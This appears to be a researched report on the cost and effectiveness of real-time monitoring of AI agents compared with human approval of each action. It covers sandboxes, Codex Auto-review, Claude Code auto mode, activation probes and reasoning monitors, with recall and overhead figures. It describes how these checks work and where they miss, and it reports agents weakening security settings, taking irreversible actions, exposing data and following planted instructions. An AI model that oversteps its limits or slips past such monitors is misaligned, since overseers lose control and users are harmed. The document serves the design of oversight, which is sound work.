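# The cost of real-time AI oversight compared with human review of every action

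## What a monitor is and what its overhead is measured against

An AI agent is a system, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent acts on its own output, so its mistake can delete a customer database before anyone has read about it. People who deploy agents therefore check the agents' actions. Checking takes time, computing and human attention, and any check will sometimes stop a harmless action or let a harmful one through.

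A monitor is any automated check on an agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activity. It can be as small as a fixed rule ("never write outside this folder") or as large as a second language model. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. The relative cost depends on how often the monitor runs, how long each check takes and what the monitor is compared with.

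### The loop

Most software agents run on the same simple loop, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes in its developer documentation. The model receives a request, a set of instructions and a list of tools. It then either answers or requests a tool call, such as "run this command". Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because the model only produces text and other software runs the tools, engineers can put a check between a request and its execution.

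In a small example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. It takes five actions: two commands, two reads and an edit. A bigger job can take dozens, and Bolin says a single message could lead to hundreds.

A check can run at several points in this loop. It can screen the user's request before the model starts. It can run after the model requests a tool call but before the call executes, which is the last chance to prevent the call's effects. If the check rejects the call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries something else. A check can also run after the tool returns but before the model reads the output. Anthropic's software lets a developer replace the output at that point, which helps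 if a web page contains planted instructions but can't undo an email the tool has already sent. Finally, a check can run after the agent finishes.

Checking only the first input and the final output misses the steps in between. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, notes that when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that gives the final answer. It advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Some failures are also visible only when several steps are viewed together. Reading a password file or opening a connection to an unknown server may be fine on its own, but doing the first and then the second is suspicious.

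### Three arrangements

Under human approval, a person approves or rejects an action before it runs. In OpenAI's version, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes from there once someone has decided, which may be much later. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. Few products ask about every action, because people who must approve many routine actions stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The European Union's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, use the term "human-in-the-loop" for the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and say that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".

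In live monitoring, a model reviews an agent's actions in place of a person. OpenAI's Codex has a mode like this, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer with limits on files and network access. When it needs to go beyond those limits, the request goes to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user, and the sandbox's limits don't change. The paper's reason for using a separate model call is that OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

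A live check can either hold an action until the check finishes or run in parallel while the agent continues. Running in parallel saves time, but OpenAI cautions that the agent may already have run tools by the time the check flags a problem.

There is disagreement over how far a model can stand in for the person. Wang and colleagues argue that it can't do so fully, because user requests are vague, the missing context exists only in the user's head, and text that fools the agent may also fool the model judging it. As of April 2026, they found no product that trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. OpenAI released Auto-review that same month. It lets a model take over more of the person's role, but it isn't quite a counterexample, since the sandbox still provides much of the protection and some denials still end with a question to the user.

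Under later review, the agent acts without waiting for review while software keeps a record, which is read afterwards, often by a model first and then by a person. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that OpenAI's system for its own coding agents examines sessions after they end, including tool use and the model's internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. The drawback is that reviewers may catch problems late. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. How much the delay matters depends on whether the action can be undone, and Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages among the irreversible ones.

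### Overhead and error rates

Latency overhead is the extra time a task takes because of the checks on it. If a task takes 10 minutes without checks and 10 minutes 30 seconds with them, the latency overhead is 30 seconds, or 5%.

Compute overhead is the computing a monitor uses as a share of the computing used by the system it watches. Language models process text in fragments called tokens. Suppose an agent processes 2 million tokens on a job and its monitor processes 100,000. If both run on the same model, the compute overhead is roughly 5%. If the monitor is a smaller model that needs a tenth of the computing per token, the overhead is roughly 0.5%. Reviewing actions later adds compute overhead but no latency overhead.

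Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches. A monitor that catches 9 harmful actions out of 10 has a recall of 90%, and the one it misses is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor wrongly flags, so a monitor that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless actions has a rate of 1%. With most monitors, a stricter setting catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. When OpenAI put an automated code reviewer into use, it chose to accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

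The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. If 10 actions in 100,000 are harmful, it is 0.01%. It looks like a background fact, but it decides what a flag is worth. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

share of flags that are real = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On those 100,000 actions, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 112 is correct. A person who spends two minutes on each flag needs about 34 hours to find the 9 harmful actions. If the false positive rate drops to 0.1% and recall stays the same, one flag in 12 is correct and review time falls by almost 90%.

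Recall can be counted per action or per run. Trębacz and colleagues report it as the share of bad test cases that the reviewer denied, and in one of their tests a case counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in the run. This is a reasonable measure, but it is easier to meet than catching each action. If a run contains three harmful actions and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, its recall is 50% per action and 87.5% per run. In some of the runs counted as caught, the first harmful action goes through before the monitor catches a later one.

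### The basic accounting

For checks that an agent has to wait for, the added waiting is a product of three numbers:

added waiting = number of actions × share checked × seconds per check

If an agent takes 100 actions and a monitor checks 20 of them at 1.5 seconds each, the checks add 20 × 1.5 = 30 seconds of waiting. Checking all 100 would add 150 seconds.

Designers have the most direct control over the share of actions that are checked. In Codex, routine actions that the sandbox already allows run without review, and OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews of mundane actions to fix the sandbox boundary first. Engineers can also arrange monitors in a cascade, where a cheap monitor checks every action and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor.

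But monitoring a smaller share of actions also limits the system's recall. Suppose 10 harmful actions occur, 8 of them reach the monitor, and it catches 90% of those. The system as a whole then catches 7.2 of the 10 on average, or 72%.

The product is a first estimate. The true figure is lower when a check runs alongside the agent, because only the part that outlasts the agent's own work adds any waiting. Rejections raise the total because the agent has to find another route. If the monitor rejects 2 of the 20 actions above and the agent spends 10 seconds on each finding an alternative, the total goes from 30 seconds to 50. If the two rejections were false positives, the extra 20 seconds had no benefit.

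The seconds per check may not stay constant either. As Bolin explains, each tool result joins the prompt for the next step, so the record keeps growing. If each of 100 actions adds 1,000 tokens and the monitor rereads the whole record each time, it reads about 5 million tokens in total, about fifty times the length of the final record. Engineers limit the added time by reusing computation on unchanged text, or by giving the monitor a condensed record, as Auto-review does.

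### Percent of what

A monitor's overhead, expressed as a percentage, depends on what it is measured against. A monitor that adds 30 seconds adds 5% to a 10-minute job and 50% to a one-minute job. The same monitor might use only 0.5% as much computing as the agent but add 20% to the price, if the agent's run costs a dollar and the monitor's calls cost 20 cents, because a provider's prices don't have to follow the computing used. If an older monitor took 3 seconds per check, this one is "50% faster", but that figure doesn't show how much time, computing or money it adds to the agent's run.

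Published overhead figures use different baselines. The monitor in *AgentBouncer* (2026) adds 38% to the price of a coding task and 79% to its duration, compared with the same agent without supervision. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports a 1.57-second check as about 42% of the agent's own time per step, while *StepGuard* (2026) reports checks of about 0.6 seconds as 7.24% of total task time. The *SAFETY SENTRY* check takes 2.6 times as long as a *StepGuard* check, but its percentage is almost six times as high because it is measured against the time for one step rather than the whole task.

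Overhead can mean the monitor's share of the total time or the increase over the time the job takes without it. A monitor that accounts for half of the total time has doubled the length of the job, so its overhead is 50% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

Auto-review's overhead also depends on what it is compared with. It takes longer than running an agent with full access and no checks, as Trębacz and colleagues plainly state. But it will usually save time compared with an agent that stops at the same boundary and waits for a person, which makes its latency overhead negative. Both comparisons are valid. The first is for developers who now let agents run unchecked, and the second is for those whose staff click "approve" all day.

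### Running, building and training

The costs discussed so far come from running a monitor and recur with every task. Srikumar and Nguyen divide them into logging, compute to detect failures, and staff to review what the monitor flags. Wages can therefore be high even when compute overhead is low.

Building the monitor is a separate expense. Someone has to write the policy, collect examples of harmful and harmless actions, perhaps train a model, and test the result. OpenAI trained its code reviewer specifically for reviewing. Most of this cost doesn't grow with use, so the cost per check falls as volume rises. Development that costs $100,000 adds one cent per check over 10 million checks, but a dollar per check over 100,000. Overhead percentages normally leave this cost out, which makes a specially trained small monitor look cheaper than it is relative to a general model that anyone can rent.

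Developers can also use a monitor while they train an agent, to score or screen its practice attempts. No user is waiting during training, so the time spent checking matters mainly as machine time, and its cost is best compared with the cost of the training run. Checking a million practice attempts for 30 seconds each would take one machine about 347 days. A thousand machines would take about eight hours, and the computing bill would be the same.

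## What it costs to ask a person about every action

Clicking "approve" takes a second, but an approval takes much longer than the click. The agent stops and the software shows a request. Someone has to notice it, leave their own work, read the request, decide, and then find their place again. The agent and the person lose different amounts of time:

agent's wait = noticing + switching + reading and deciding

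person's time = switching + reading and deciding + getting back to work

Studies have timed how long people take to read an agent's request and decide on it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied all 18 actions in a simulated day of errands. They took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per request. The requests were easy to read, such as adding $12 of travel insurance to a trip. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided on requests from office work. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description of the action, and 38.6 seconds when the screen also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps.

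Participants in both studies were already looking at the screen, so these times include almost none of the time it takes to notice a request and switch to it. In ordinary work, that can take far longer than the decision. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub. The median time from proposal to review was 3.9 hours in the earlier part of each reviewer's record and 13.5 hours in the later part. These figures give an idea of how long a request can wait once it joins a list, but they don't carry over to a prompt on a screen, because a proposed change is a finished piece of work and nobody expects an answer within seconds. If an agent asks for permission at 10 p.m. and its user next looks at 8 a.m., the request waits ten hours for a 15-second decision.

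### When requests outrun the reviewer

At 15 seconds per decision, one person working flat out clears 240 requests an hour. If 300 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After an eight-hour day it stands at 480 requests, which is two hours of work, and the next day adds another 480. With λ for the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ for the number the person can clear,

backlog after *t* hours = (λ − μ) × *t*, if λ is larger than μ

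This has no upper limit. Working through lunch only helps if it raises μ above λ.

Waits become long well before that point, because requests bunch together. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary at random around an average of *s* seconds, the average time from request to decision is *s* / (1 − λ/μ). For an average review of 15 seconds, that is 30 seconds if requests fill half of the reviewer's time, two and a half minutes at 90%, and 25 minutes at 99%. So a reviewer who is supposed to answer quickly has to spend much of the day with nothing to review.

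If agents stop and wait for each review, the queue can only grow so long, because a waiting agent sends no further requests, but the agents sit idle. Suppose each agent works for two minutes between requests and each review takes 15 seconds. One person who does nothing else can keep up with at most nine agents. Adding more gets no more work done, because the person can still review only 240 requests an hour. With 18 agents, for example, each runs at half speed.

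### Three hours of clicking

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI from April 2026. They label it illustrative because the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the actions. The other 720 needed a decision, and under manual approval each would have interrupted someone. At an assumed 15 seconds each, those decisions would take three hours.

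The total depends heavily on how long each decision takes. At Yan's 8 seconds it is about an hour and a half, and at the 38.6 seconds people needed to read a full log it is nearly eight hours. If people also need a minute to get back into their own work after each interruption, that adds another 12 hours. The sandbox removes 93% of the requests before any person or model has to judge them. Without it, somebody would have to decide on all 10,000 actions, which would take almost 42 hours at 15 seconds each.

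Auto-review denied 7 of the 720 requests. If those were the only ones worth stopping, a person would have to spend 26 minutes reading about 103 requests to find each one. Someone who approved everything without reading would be right 99% of the time, which makes it hard to keep reading the requests.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the requests that Auto-review handles include commands that need extra permissions, network connections that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and first visits to a website. The reviewing agent receives the exact action and a condensed record of the conversation and tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context using read-only checks. At its April release, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

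When Auto-review denies a request, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. In the snapshot, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Interruptions fell 240-fold, from 720 to 3, similar to the roughly 200-fold drop that Trębacz and colleagues report for OpenAI's own use. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, the software interrupts the agent. A user can also override a denial for one retry of that exact action, which goes through review again.

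OpenAI tested the reviewer's recall mostly on constructed cases, because its real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went too far on its own, for example by weakening a security setting or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of the cases in which planted text had led the agent to run remote code, steal secrets or upload files. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI's researchers also considered most of the missed cases minor. On a harder test that measures recall per run, recall was 96.1%.

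Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is a false positive rate only if the users were right to approve those requests. Some may have been requests that users approved carelessly and Auto-review was right to refuse.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

The three hours might be worth spending if people judged requests much better than a model does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test so far of whether they do. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, its counterpart to Auto-review, a classifier checks the agent's tool calls so the user no longer has to.

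Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command ran.

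The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having a person check everything it let through would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Approval fatigue clearly reduced the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because even fresh testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through. On these figures, shorter sessions or more breaks would at best bring people back to blocking about one in six.

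Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how a reviewer's fatigue affects how many actions should be sent to them. The simulated reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity, and then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. A language model scored each action's risk and passed the riskier ones to the reviewer. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw the riskiest 72%. With a capacity of 25, the figures were 57% and 42%.

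The result follows from the assumed decline, as Turan points out, and no real reviewer starts out perfect. But the argument also holds with Anthropic's numbers. Suppose that a person who sees every request catches 5% of the dangerous ones, and that a filter could pass on a small share of requests that includes 90% of the dangerous ones. A person who stays fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous requests they see would then catch about 15% of the total. That is three times as many for much less work, but still very few.

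### What approval rates can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many users approve them without thinking. The rate alone can't establish this, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 99% of them. Auto-review also approves about 99%. Only a test with planted harmful commands can tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

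Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. A rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous, since the user may have wanted the work done differently.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

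This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it doesn't cover unflagged sessions. If each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions among 10,000, and the safety systems flagged about 160 manual sessions and about 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the true rates were identical. Users also may choose their mode based on the kind of work they are about to do.

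### How friction turns checks off

People who are tired of prompts may stop reading them, or they may change their settings to get fewer. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch Codex to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything, and others who write broad allow-rules. An allow-rule tells the software to stop asking about commands that match a pattern. It can be as narrow as the one command that runs a project's tests, but a rule for every command that begins with "python" allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or open network connections as easily as a shell command can. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One user had a rule that always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its protections off.

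Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for Python or a similar interpreter, which has the same effect. At some point, 62% of users had turned on the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

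If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, a reviewer who catches every dangerous action they see still catches only 75% overall. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of those they see, as the testers did, catches about 10% overall. Broad allow-rules lower both overall rates further. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier too.

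Evidence from outside the two companies supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report the sessions that went well.

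In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, because few people like to admit this. One interviewee complained that having to click every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

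### Where independent experiments disagree

Anthropic published its study in the same article that announced auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in the result. It also chose the dangerous commands and built the classifier that it tested on them. The comparison measures only recall, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the classifier in this experiment. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

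In independent experiments, people did better than 13.6%, though still not well. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 participants approved and many may have wanted. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68%.

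In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the unsafe requests were harder to spot. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Participants denied 45.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short prompt, 56.7% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 67.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. They denied the most, 75.8%, when the screen also stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one.

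Better information therefore helps a lot, but it slows people down. They took 33.2 seconds per decision with the best screen, so OpenAI's 720 requests would take 6.6 hours, compared with 3.3 hours with the short prompt. The approval rate for harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. The best screen's advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

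In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how programmers review finished work. They had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered code that passed the visible tests but had a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

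| Study | What people reviewed | Harmful or faulty cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | commands in a coding session | one per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | office actions | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | office actions | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | finished code with a hidden defect | 2 of 6 | 39.4% |

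The lowest rate comes from the study in which dangerous requests were rarest. Rarity is a plausible cause, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. In Yan's and Hossain's experiments, participants' whole task was to judge requests, and dangerous ones came up repeatedly. Anthropic's testers were there to write code and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Real use is closer to Anthropic's setup in this respect, and dangerous requests are probably even rarer in real use.

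The studies also differ on whether reviewers get better or worse with repetition. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. Yu and colleagues found a slower change in the same direction over seven months of real work. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. The agents' code may have improved in that time, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues got better, fixing 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

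A likely reason is that the programmers saw the results of their first three solutions before they started the second round. Someone who approves a command normally gets no such feedback, because a harmful approval and a harmless one look the same at the time. The effect of a warning may also be short-lived. In a small sample, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

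Whether a model does better than a person depends on which of them makes the final decision. Yan also tested a design in which a model let 8 of the 18 actions run and sent the other 10, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. Users then approved 46% of the excessive actions, so the design blocked slightly fewer of them than asking the user about every action did. It also saved little time (120 seconds in total against 142), probably because the requests the model removed were the easy ones. Anthropic's classifier blocks actions itself, which may account for much of its advantage.

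Two smaller experiments had mixed results, according to a summary by Hossain and colleagues. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged the finished work of an agent that operates a computer. A display that helped them find errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. Overseeing the agent helped them avoid manipulative web pages, but it narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

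### Decisions worth a person's time

Reviewing plans is a good use of a person's time. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, and one decision covers many actions. If a reviewer spends two minutes on a plan that leads to 50 actions, the review takes 2.4 seconds per action and interrupts the reviewer once. But a plan can't cover what the agent decides later, for instance after reading a web page with planted instructions, so the actions still need some automated check.

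People are also the right ones to ask when it's unclear what the user wants, because the user may be the only one who knows. Wang and colleagues cite work in which agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74% better at their tasks than agents that couldn't. To answer such a question, the person supplies information the agent lacks, whereas a permission prompt requires them to spot a danger in a technical command.

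Some steps are rare but have high stakes. In the article that reports the 13.6%, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let the classifier approve messages to other people. These are marketing interviews, but they are consistent with the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

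The burden is small if such requests are rare. Only 3 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot ended with a question to the user, so a person could spend five minutes on each and finish in 15 minutes. It is less certain that they would decide well. The evidence for using people this way comes mostly from what they say and choose, and none of these experiments tested rare, well-explained, high-stakes requests about the reviewer's own systems. Yan's participants approved nearly half of what a model had selected for their review, so making requests rare won't be enough if the prompt doesn't also explain what the action would do.

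Some decisions shouldn't come up as prompts. Yan let another group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. For access to private information, "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and no useful ones, but 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the agent then asked to read their bank transactions and private messages, those 23 people approved 32 of the 46 requests.

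## What one automated check costs in time and computing

The simplest automated monitor is ordinary software that checks each requested action against a standing rule, such as "never read my bank transactions". It uses the least time and computing, and answers almost at once. At the other extreme, a large model reads the record of the agent's work and reasons about it for half a minute before giving a verdict. The monitors in between differ in what they read, how much they compute and, above all, how much text they generate.

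### Fixed rules

A rule can apply to an action alone or also depend on the actions before it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes earlier actions into account, built for agents that handle airline bookings, retail orders and files. One of its rules allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that none of the flights has been flown. When the agent requests a cancellation, the monitor provisionally adds the request to its log of tool calls, then searches the log for an earlier check on the same reservation. If it finds none, it blocks the call and tells the agent which check to make first.

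The delay depends on how many rules apply and how long the log is. The airline tasks have 24 rules, but most requests trigger only a few because the rules are indexed by the tools they mention. An ordinary processor can easily search a log of a hundred entries, and He and colleagues describe the time per check as negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond.

Rules take longer to write than to run. Writing them took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, even with a language model producing the first draft, and the researchers still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

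### Activation probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list in each of its layers. The length of the list is called the model's width. An activation probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the agent's internal state resembles the states that preceded bad actions in the training examples. The agent's model computes these lists anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per number:

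probe's operations per token ≈ 2 × layers read × width

A separate monitoring model has to pass each token through its own parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. Each parameter also takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

separate model's operations per token ≈ 2 × parameters

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8 billion parameters. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 32 × 4,096, or about 262,000, operations per token. A second copy of the model needs about 16 billion, or 61,000 times as many. This ratio grows with model size because the number of parameters in a layer rises roughly with the square of the width. For the largest Llama 3.1, with 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 405 billion parameters, it is about 196,000. Even a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters would still need about 7,600 times as many operations as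 a probe on the 8B model.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) measured a probe of this kind on four open models. The probe runs once per action, after the agent finishes reasoning and before it writes the tool call. It reads five layers with two sets of weights, so the formula gives 2 × 10 × width. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a width of 2,880, that is 57,600 operations, close to the researchers' count of 57,642. An ordinary processor finished the calculation in 9 to 19 microseconds, depending on the model.

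Those microseconds cover only the final arithmetic on the model's internal numbers. If the software that runs the agent doesn't save those numbers, the text has to go through the model again. With that extra pass, a check took 32 to 97 milliseconds on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-center chips. That is thousands of times longer than the arithmetic alone, but less than 2% of the time the agents took for a turn.

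Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, report a longer delay for a probe called DART. It looks for attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps, so it measures how far the agent's internal state has moved since the start. If *h*₀ is the state at the start, *h*ₜ the latest state and *u* the direction associated with unsafe behavior, the score is

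score = (*h*ₜ − *h*₀) · *u*

The difference between the first and latest states equals the sum of all the movements along the way, because the states in between cancel out. The monitor therefore needs only those two states, however long the run has been. The monitor added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step on six open models. The arithmetic can't take that long, so nearly all of the delay probably comes from computing and extracting the state. The models ran in compressed form on MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. This setup is much slower than using an Nvidia H100.

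Probes also require access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents an agent's model over the internet normally doesn't have. The company could instead have an open model read the agent's transcript and attach a probe to that model, but it would then pay for a second model to read the whole transcript. Fayyazi and colleagues tried this on transcripts from closed models. Their probe scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, and the result wasn't statistically significant.

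### Small classifiers and one-word verdicts

A small classifier is a separate model trained to answer one question about a text. It reads the agent's request and some context and outputs a score. Its delay depends on its size and on the length of the text:

operations per check ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read

A classifier with 1 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations to read 4,000 tokens. An H100 GPU can do nearly 1,000 trillion a second at its peak, so the check takes at least 8 milliseconds, and in practice a few times that. If the classifier runs on another company's servers, the network delay may be longer than the computing time.

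A general language model can do the same job if its answer is limited to a word or two. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta, labels a text as safe or unsafe. In the tests in *AgentBouncer*, using it to check every tool call cost about 0.023 cents per check. Using a model that reasoned before it answered cost about 0.047 cents per check. The two checks used different models and different text, so the shorter answer explains only part of the difference in cost.

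A larger model that gives a one-word verdict can still be quick, because most of its work is reading.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

A reasoning monitor is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It uses about the same number of operations to read a token as to write one, but writing takes far longer.

When a model reads, all the text is already available, so the chip can process hundreds or thousands of tokens together and fetch each parameter from memory once for the whole group. The model has to write one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it. The chip therefore fetches all the parameters again for every token it generates, and spends most of that time waiting for data from memory.

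The reasoning monitor that Fayyazi and colleagues tested uses Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that applies about 26 billion parameters to each token. If each parameter takes two bytes, an H100 chip has to fetch about 51 gigabytes for every token the model writes. The chip can fetch 3.35 terabytes a second, so each written token takes at least 15 milliseconds. The monitor wrote an average of 1,823 tokens per check, which takes about 28 seconds at that speed. It also read roughly 2,000 tokens per check, which would take only about a tenth of a second at the chip's full speed. The measured average was 33 seconds per check, and one check in ten took 55 seconds or more.

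The agents took less time than the monitor. A turn took 5.8 seconds for gpt-oss, 8.8 for Google's Gemma-4 and 30 for Qwen3.8. The monitor processed 7 to 16 times as many tokens to judge an action as the agent had processed to choose it. Even when it reused earlier work, the monitor needed 4 to 8 times as many operations as the two agents that apply nearly all their parameters to every token. It needed 41 to 64 times as many as gpt-oss and Gemma-4, which apply only a small part of their parameters to each token.

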